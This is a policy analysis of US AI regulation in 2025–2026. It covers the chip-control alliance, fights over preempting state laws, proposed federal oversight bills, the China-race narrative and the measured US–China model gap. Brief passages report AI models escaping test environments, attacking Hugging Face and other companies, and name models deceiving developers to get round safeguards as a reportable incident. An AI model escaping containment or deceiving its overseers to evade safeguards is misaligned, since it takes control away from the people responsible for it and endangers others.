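The GAIN AI Act failed in the same negotiations, so the safety groups lost the chip fight they had joined with hawks but won on preemption with different partners. ARI credited the preemption win to state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. ARI belonged to that coalition and had an interest in praising it, but other reporting is consistent with its account. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quoted Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement. Weigel also reported that Democrats had won that month's elections wherever they campaigned for limits on AI.

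The two outcomes are weak evidence that parents and unions make better partners than hawks, because the groups had a harder task on chips. They needed negotiators to keep a new law in the bill, whereas on preemption they needed them to leave one out. Leaders in a hurry to pass a defense bill tend to drop anything that might sink it, and in both cases they left existing law as it was. The outcomes are better evidence about the argument from competition with China, which failed both when the groups used it to defend the GAIN AI Act and when Trump used it to demand preemption.

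The victory on preemption was also incomplete. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barring states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one that relies on notices and, according to the privacy group EPIC, drops many safety and testing requirements.

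Still, Congress had left states free to act, and in late 2026 most of the specific legal duties on America's leading AI developers came from state laws, on which chip hawks in Congress had no vote. Tam lists several in *United States*, a lawyer's guide for companies. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

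### What federal oversight exists or is proposed

Federal oversight is still voluntary. An executive order from early June invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review, according to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In early August the government introduced a voluntary pre-release security review, apparently to carry out the order. In September the review's terms were still unclear and industry observers doubted that it would have much force, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

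The case for this review seems to have rested mainly on cybersecurity. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unusual hacking abilities. Until then, he writes, the administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and dealt with the subject mostly by trying to override state safety laws.

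Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing in September 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a certain level of compute would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market. The bill's opening section justifies this by citing concerns that include national security, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and the labour market.

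The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan, combined duties on developers with preemption of state laws on how companies develop models. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, defended preemption by saying America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called restricting the states "a generational mistake", and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also opposed it. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI refused to accept the draft even as a basis for discussion.

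Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. Its safety rules went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license those organisations and receive the reports. Reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get round safeguards, and loss of control, which the groups' chip letters had not mentioned.

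Houchin's argument had changed too. In the July announcement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, she pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors", though she still mentioned staying ahead of adversaries. Obernolte similarly combined protection from catastrophic risk with American leadership, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's Republican backers cited both loss of control and competition. In June, Houchin had used China to justify limiting the states, but in July the backers used the escape to justify duties on developers.

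The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Some safety advocates still liked it, including Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing. She called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version in which federal rules would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, and some critics were not reassured. At a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" as he attacked the bill's three-year limit on state laws (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

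Also on 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, by giving the government emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. It would also impose civil penalties and let states adopt stricter rules. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy argues that developers should show they have "done their homework" before a wide release. None of the three mentions China, children or jobs.

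Conservative activists have asked Trump for something similar. Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight* describes an open letter, led by the group Humans First, that urges him to order mandatory safety testing before developers release their most capable models. The signatories compare this to certifying aircraft and warn of cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation and threats to elections and infrastructure. The signatories include Steve Bannon and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

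Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI signed both this letter and the June 2026 letter on chips, so he connects the two campaigns. Bannon is also hostile to Beijing, but he turned against the AI companies during the moratorium fight, before the groups' main chip campaign began. The letter is good evidence that part of the right wants oversight, but weak evidence that chip legislation persuaded anyone to support it.

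### The record of nine supporters of chip controls

Negotiators kept preemption out of the 2025 defense bill without a recorded vote, so the clearest votes on it are from Trump's budget bill. Senators voted directly on the moratorium, while representatives voted on the large tax and spending bill that contained it. The last column of the table shows who led four proposals for federal duties: the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, the June 2026 draft, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline.

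| Lawmaker | Part in the chip bills | Vote on preemption, 2025 | Led a federal oversight proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Jim Banks (R) | GAIN AI Act; Senate AI OVERWATCH Act | To strip the moratorium | No |
| Sen. Tom Cotton (R) | Senate Chip Security Act | To strip the moratorium | No |
| Sen. Pete Ricketts (R) | Sponsor of chip bills | To strip the moratorium | No, though a network that favours AI regulation backed his campaign |
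| Sen. Elizabeth Warren (D) | Senate AI OVERWATCH Act; supports all three bills | To strip the moratorium | No |
| Sen. Chuck Schumer (D) | Co-sponsor of the Senate MATCH Act | To strip the moratorium | No, but demanded a briefing on frontier testing in September 2026 |
| Rep. John Moolenaar (R) | Chairs the select committee that recommended the MATCH Act | For the budget bill with the moratorium | No |
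| Rep. Brian Mast (R) | House AI OVERWATCH Act | For the budget bill with the moratorium | No |
| Rep. Bill Huizenga (R) | House Chip Security Act | For the budget bill with the moratorium | No |
| Rep. Bill Foster (D) | Co-sponsor of the House Chip Security Act | Against the budget bill | No |

The differences in the voting column mostly reflect party and chamber. All but five House Republicans voted for the budget bill, and every Democrat who voted opposed it. Mast, Huizenga and Moolenaar may have given the moratorium no more weight in their votes than Greene, who voted for the bill and later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

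The last column is a little more informative, but its standard is strict. A lawmaker marked "no" may still co-sponsor a bill months after its release, press for oversight in committee, or support it in private. The senators had fewer chances to lead, since three of the four proposals began in the House. In September, the Senate was also working on a bipartisan bill that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic dangers, but nobody had published a text.

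Nine people are too few to prove much, as a rough calculation shows. Four House Republicans publicly led or promoted the proposals in the table: Obernolte, Houchin, Maloy and Scott Franklin of Florida. They make up about 2 per cent of their party in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin names Senators Hawley, Blackburn and John Kennedy of Louisiana as Republican leaders on AI. They make up about 6 per cent of their party in the Senate. If the six Republicans in the table were no more likely than their colleagues to take such a role, there would be about an 80 per cent chance that none of them did. If working with safety groups had tripled their chances, the probability that none did would still be nearly half. It would fall below 2 per cent only if working with those groups had given each of them an even chance of leading on oversight.

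The alliance therefore did not turn chip hawks into consistent supporters of oversight, though the group is too small to reveal a small effect. Hawley shows that a senator can hold both views. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China almost entirely, and eight months later he proposed mandatory testing. The groups have little basis for claiming that they persuaded him.

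Anthropic, one of the strongest corporate supporters of chip controls, is harder to classify. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were. Amodei's outline at the end of November was much tougher, and included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic had supported export controls just as firmly while it was circulating the weaker draft.

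### The summer's incidents as a rival explanation

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported a similar failure. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, accused them of "gambling with our lives", and Amodei called for a slower pace four days after Coxon quit the industry. Schumer then demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

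The sponsors' explanations suggest that they were responding to the incidents rather than to the alliance. Houchin, Jacobs and Beyer all cited recent failures when they announced their bills, and none mentioned chip exports. Lieu, who co-sponsored a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, argued simply that people must be able to turn off AI that goes rogue. If the chip campaign had led sponsors to support oversight, at least some would probably have mentioned smuggling or Chinese access to compute.

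Schumer came closest to linking chip controls with oversight of American developers when he asked for a briefing on frontier testing, Chinese access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. But he had organised Senate forums on AI in 2023, before the groups took up chip bills, and the party he leads already favoured more regulation.

The incidents do not explain everything either. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing ten months before the Hugging Face attack, Mythos had alarmed officials in April, and the June draft already contained the core of the FRONTIER Act. The summer's failures probably made existing proposals more urgent and gave sponsors a concrete example to cite, and no one can show that the alliance had as much effect.

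The November elections are a third possible explanation, especially for the change to the FRONTIER Act. Trahan released her revised version 16 days after Democrats won the House, when she no longer needed to offer Republicans as much on preemption. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure may reflect concern about electricity bills as much as fear of runaway AI, since the question combined AI with data centres and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

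Neither the incidents nor the election had produced a federal law by early December. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. But the bill's authors were still rewriting it as the year ended, while the chip bills were on their way into the defense package.

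### The Republican votes that oversight still needs

Chip hawks may matter more in the Congress that meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives. If they all voted for an oversight bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, down from 13. To override a veto from Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

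Those numbers are based on a united Democratic Party, but Democrats are divided. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, while others want only tougher reviews or reporting. Wiblin expects the narrower measures to do best. He sees signs that whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and shutdown requirements could attract large majorities in both chambers, and he thinks the two parties already agree on stronger export controls.

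Banks and Ricketts will both remain in the Senate. Ricketts is the more interesting case because the campaign network that Carson helped create supported him in his primary. If he votes for mandatory incident reporting over Trump's objection, the groups will have their first good evidence that a chip hawk can become an ally on oversight.

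## Whether the groups strengthened the race narrative in Washington

The chip campaign won little new support for oversight and may have weakened existing support. Safety groups told Congress that America had to stay ahead of China, and opponents of regulation use the same premise to argue against rules for American developers. ARI's president, Brad Carson, has himself said that the need to win is the strongest argument against guardrails. How much harm the safety groups did depends on who created the race narrative, how often it leads lawmakers to reject oversight, and whether lawmakers believe it more firmly because the groups repeated it.

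### Who built the narrative

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has long warned that talk of a race could help start one. *When the Chips are Down*, a paper he wrote with Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who created the race narrative. It traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu told much of the story in Transformer, drawing on advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions, government contracts, grants and officials' careers. Such evidence can show who made the argument, when, and what they stood to gain, but not how many people they persuaded.

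In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

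Defence contractors made the same case for different reasons. Palantir and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large military contracts in those years. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

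Liu also names people and funders close to AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which paid for work at CSET and RAND, had once given OpenAI $30 million, and its founder joined Anthropic in 2025. Some of Biden's officials also took up the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting lead for whichever country built AGI first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularized the phrase in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book that did much to start the modern debate about AI risk. Zuckerberg's argument against breaking up Facebook relied only on the threat to market share and technical leadership. The officials' version suggested that the country in second place would stay there, so even a short delay could seem unacceptable. People who worried about AI risk bear more responsibility for this version than for the general story of competition.

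Hashim and Liu, who wrote the paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, have their own ties to this network. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, and the foundation also supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu was a resident journalist. Liu disclosed the funding and listed Open Philanthropy among those who appear to have shaped Biden's policy, which makes it less likely that these ties led the writers to blame the companies and spare their funder. Ó hÉigeartaigh's previous work is a likelier source of bias, since he had already concluded that American actors invented most of the race.

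*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) places more of the responsibility on governments. Its review of academic and policy writing found that officials and policy pundits largely drive the narrative because they see AI's military uses as key to national security. On this account, companies took advantage of a fear officials already had. Liu's chronology partly supports this, since it includes Defense Secretary Mark Esper's 2019 appeal to technology firms and the national commission that Eric Schmidt chaired. The two accounts are hard to separate when the same people move between companies, commissions and government. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes the race as a sporadic talking point that grew into an institutional position through joint projects between government, the military and industry.

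Democrats believed in the race as well. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). Officials also mentioned ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in private they cared most about keeping China from winning the race. Chuck Schumer warned in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead in AI and set the rules for everyone. Within days of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model, he told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

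### The race as a reason against rules

The 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047 was an early test of the China-competition argument against a rule for the largest AI developers. Andreessen Horowitz funded the campaign's website, and the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that Chinese global dominance was the greatest risk AI posed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The campaign may have influenced him, but his stated reason doesn't show it.

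The argument moved to Washington in March 2025, when technology companies sent the White House their suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, according to Transformer. OpenAI also warned that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, partly for the same reason. In May, Senator Ted Cruz announced his hearing on winning the race, saying the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate Commerce Committee, which he chairs, described the choice as between entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command-and-control policies".

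Lobbyists and advertisers then used the argument to defend the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes a trade group leader who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and an advertisement that warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Leading the Future, the campaign network that favours lighter regulation, says in its mission statement that it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", WYSU (2026) reports. When Weigel asked one of its leaders about its campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, the leader responded by asking who people would rather have in control of AI's effects on children, privacy and jobs, "The United States or China?" Bores said his opponents seemed to be looking for a bogeyman.

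By the spring of 2026 people were also citing China to defend data centres. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a theory, which experts thought far-fetched, that Chinese propaganda was behind local opposition to the centres. The China specialist Samm Sacks said Chinese state media were exploiting an argument that Americans had started. She had once said that attaching China to anything would get it done in Washington, but she now warned that the word would lose its meaning if it were attached to everything.

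In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not impose a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times repeated the remark from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Johnson's view carries more weight than that of most people who make this argument, because the speaker largely decides what the House votes on. But he also said that AI companies could regulate themselves. That argument doesn't depend on China, so competition with China may not be why he opposes new rules.

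| When | Who cited the race | What they opposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Website funded by Andreessen Horowitz | California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed the bill |
| Spring 2025 | Cruz and trade groups | State AI laws | The Senate stripped the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | President Trump | State AI laws | Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, and Trump signed an order against state laws |
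| Late 2025 | A leader of Leading the Future | The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act | The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027 |
| September 2026 | Speaker Johnson | A moratorium on AI development | Congress had passed no oversight law by early December |

In these cases the argument did badly when its users asked Congress to take powers away from the states, because governors, parents and many Republicans wanted the states to keep those powers. Opponents of regulation who used it did better when they needed only a veto or a delay. Much of that advantage would exist without the China argument, since most bills fail anyway. The argument is probably most useful to politicians who are already reluctant to regulate, because concern for national security sounds better than deference to an industry.

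### A legal critique of the argument

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win it. The belief that it would, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", holds up only if a lead gained through speed lasts, safety rules greatly slow developers, and faster development without those rules makes the country safer.

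Abiri thinks all three assumptions are wrong. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. Global Times cites a 2026 Stanford University figure of 2.7 per cent, so on this measure Chinese developers had nearly caught up. But a small gap in test scores can still represent months of work, which matters to people who want a lead. On the second, Abiri relies mostly on research finding that environmental rules do little harm to competitiveness and sometimes push companies to innovate. Carmakers had years to adapt to those rules, though, while AI developers release new models every few months.

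Abiri's third objection is the strongest. He argues that without safety rules, hostile governments can spread disinformation more easily, more people become able to make biological weapons, and companies may release AI that nobody can control. A country could win the race and still suffer all three. If he is right, even a senator who cares only about beating China should want American developers to test their models.

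He is less convincing on politics. He calls the national security argument against regulation nearly irresistible, but almost every senator rejected it in the moratorium vote. He shows how often officials and companies linked the race to deregulation, but not that this changed anyone's decision.

Some people who want to win the race also want rules. *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that China will win if nobody uses American technology, and that people will use it only if they trust it. Heritage therefore wants Congress to pass federal standards before considering whether to override state laws. Democrats have argued for years that good guardrails would help America lead. A safety group could use the same argument with a hawk without giving up its purpose, but the chip letters did not include it.

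### What race language does to public opinion

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether race language makes people less willing to regulate AI. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the closest one, a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. One quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The third paired the same risk with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people.

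The researchers then asked whether America should invest more in military AI even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantage. Neither the article about staying ahead nor Hawking's appeal changed the answers much. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent.

Even the comparison group had just read about an arms race, so the experiment shows how people who already believe in a race respond to hearing more about it. Congressional aides in 2025 were in roughly that position. If the result carries over, another letter about staying ahead of China would have changed few minds, but a letter about the dangers of racing might have changed some. In that case, the groups could have harmed oversight most by leaving out that warning.

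The result may not carry over to Washington. The researchers tested ordinary people, who answered questions right after reading one short article, while an aide hears the same argument for years. The questions were about military spending and cooperation with China, and someone who wants less military spending does not necessarily want safety audits. With about 500 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a small effect.

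Polls since then suggest that most Americans want to lead in AI but would still accept rules that put the lead at risk. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans chose regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey by the same firm, majorities supported both stricter rules at home and slowing China's AI development, which is close to the safety groups' position.

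Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of Republicans, whose votes the groups were trying to win, call American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. It also reports that three times as many Americans think China is ahead as think America is. Most specialists think America is ahead, so the finding suggests that fear of losing spreads easily without accurate information about the competition. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who said they knew AI applications well cared more about American leadership than others did. Lawmakers who learn more about AI may therefore become more worried about China, whoever briefs them.

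Organisations that want regulation have commissioned similar polls. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports one from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers with an obvious interest in AI rules. Time covered a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for guardrails, in which 63 per cent of 1,040 Americans wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. The institute's *New Polling*, on another survey, publicised support for guardrails alongside support for keeping AI "out of the hands of enemies". Keeping AI from enemies involves rivalry with China, but it does not require America to build faster.

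### What the safety groups added

The race narrative was dominant in Washington before the safety groups began their main chip campaign. ARI's letter about "the global AI race" in April 2025 came after the fight over SB 1047, Vice President Vance's speech in Paris and the proposals from OpenAI and Google, so it cannot have caused any of them. House Republicans proposed the moratorium the following month, but they had plenty of encouragement besides the letter.

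The companies also had far more money to spread the message. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million, over twice what Carson's network hoped to raise, and the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran television advertisements about the race. Carson's network mostly talked about subjects other than the race. If the safety groups had said nothing about China, members of Congress would still have heard about the race from the president, both parties' leaders and the largest AI companies. On this evidence, the groups probably added very little to the narrative.

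A critic can reply that who makes the argument matters more than how often it is made. Lawmakers expect companies to say that regulation will help China, so they can discount the claim. They have less reason to discount a group that wants regulation and still says America must stay ahead. The groups could therefore have influenced people who distrust the industry, particularly Democrats who see ARI as an ally. This is plausible, but those Democrats had already heard about the race from Biden and Schumer.

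The critic would have much better evidence if opponents of oversight had quoted the groups in their own defence. The statements from Cruz, Johnson, OpenAI and Google described above cite competition with China directly, without relying on a safety group's authority. Nvidia and David Sacks also had a reason not to quote the groups, since they could hardly treat people they called "doomers" as experts on national security. But the June 2026 chip letter warned that Chinese gains would make the race harder to win, and opponents could easily quote that warning against the FRONTIER Act. Its signatories could answer that they had asked for fewer chips in China and had not opposed testing models in America.

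Counting mentions of the race with China in congressional hearings would help only if the count separated the arguments they were used to support. An overall rise after April 2025 could be due to DeepSeek, Trump's AI Action Plan or Nvidia's lobbying. It would be better evidence of the safety groups' influence if only members who had met them began citing the race as a reason to oppose domestic AI rules.

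Anthropic has done more than any advocacy group to link AI safety with American primacy. Amodei told senators in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". In a March 2025 submission that Abiri quotes, the company supported the government's effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance". Anthropic is a commercial ally of the groups, so its statements do not necessarily represent their views. Amodei has since called for a slower pace, and he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. Johnson could therefore reject the slowdown using an objection that Amodei, its best-known advocate, had already raised.

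The safety groups could strengthen the race narrative most clearly through the text of a law. ARI endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose Senate version calls for a plan to win the AI race. Nothing suggests that ARI wrote that wording, and the final defense package may not include it. If it does, officials will be legally instructed to treat AI as a race, and opponents of oversight could cite that instruction for years. The bill's limits on chip sales would work just as well without the race wording.

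## Whether the controls slowed China or hardened its response

Chip controls directly reduce risk only if they slow Chinese developers, and they intensify a race only if Beijing responds by speeding up AI development. By late 2026 there was good evidence that Chinese companies were short of chips and some months behind American ones. It was much less clear how much of the delay the controls had caused or how they had affected Beijing's intentions.

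### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model was first as good as a new Chinese one. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a set of tests, some of them private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute for open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names the American models that GLM-5.2 matched when the Beijing company Z.ai released it in June. The gaps in the table come from the models' release dates.

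| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, all skills | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking skills | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
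| British institute, in The Decoder | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight measure different gaps. Epoch compared the best open-weight models from any country with the best closed ones, while CAISI compared one Chinese model with the leading American models.

The measured gap also depends on the test. On a well-known public coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a coding test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42 and 78. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or its answers can leak into the training data, so public tests probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record, but such percentages can mislead because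 the best models get nearly everything right on some tests. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, which left GPT-5.5 almost no room to do better.

In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release had reset the race overnight. British and American government testers soon found the model significantly below the frontier at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The two results can both be right because they measure different skills.

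The four-month gap in hacking ability may matter most for safety. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software. Anyone can download it and remove any safeguards it has. Defenders therefore had about four months after the release of Opus 4.6 before anyone could run a similar model without supervision.

### Why the gap is smaller than the chips predict

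American laboratories are less far ahead of Chinese ones than their advantage in chips would predict. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The measured lead is about seven months. ChinaTalk would add two months to the measured lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. About four months of the predicted lead remain unexplained.

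Distillation could account for all of them. The Institute for Progress estimates that it lets Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 months, though it had little evidence beyond a few cases such as DeepSeek's own experiments. The practice has grown. Anthropic counted 16 million suspicious exchanges in February and nearly 200 million in September, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

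Chip laws do not cover distillation. Toner (2026) told senators that American companies treat it as a breach of their terms of service, and the companies have had to build most of the defences against it themselves. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk is more cautious, because a developer who uses a model to write software still sees the code and the steps the model took, even when the company hides the model's reasoning. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

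Chinese engineers have also found ways to do more with fewer chips, but this probably explains less of the gap, because good methods spread in both directions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how quickly ideas spread once someone shows they work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

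Smuggled and rented chips, by contrast, give Chinese companies more compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. One starts from indictments and news reports, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false claims and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. Together they suggest that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch also quotes an earlier estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The Action Fund used the same estimate without giving a range.

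Rented chips are harder to count. The Institute for Progress puts them at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) thinks renting could add more than 60 per cent to the compute China owns, which would make it nearer two-fifths of the total. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suspected that Washington had deliberately tolerated renting because it let the American government see what Chinese companies were doing and kept them paying American suppliers.

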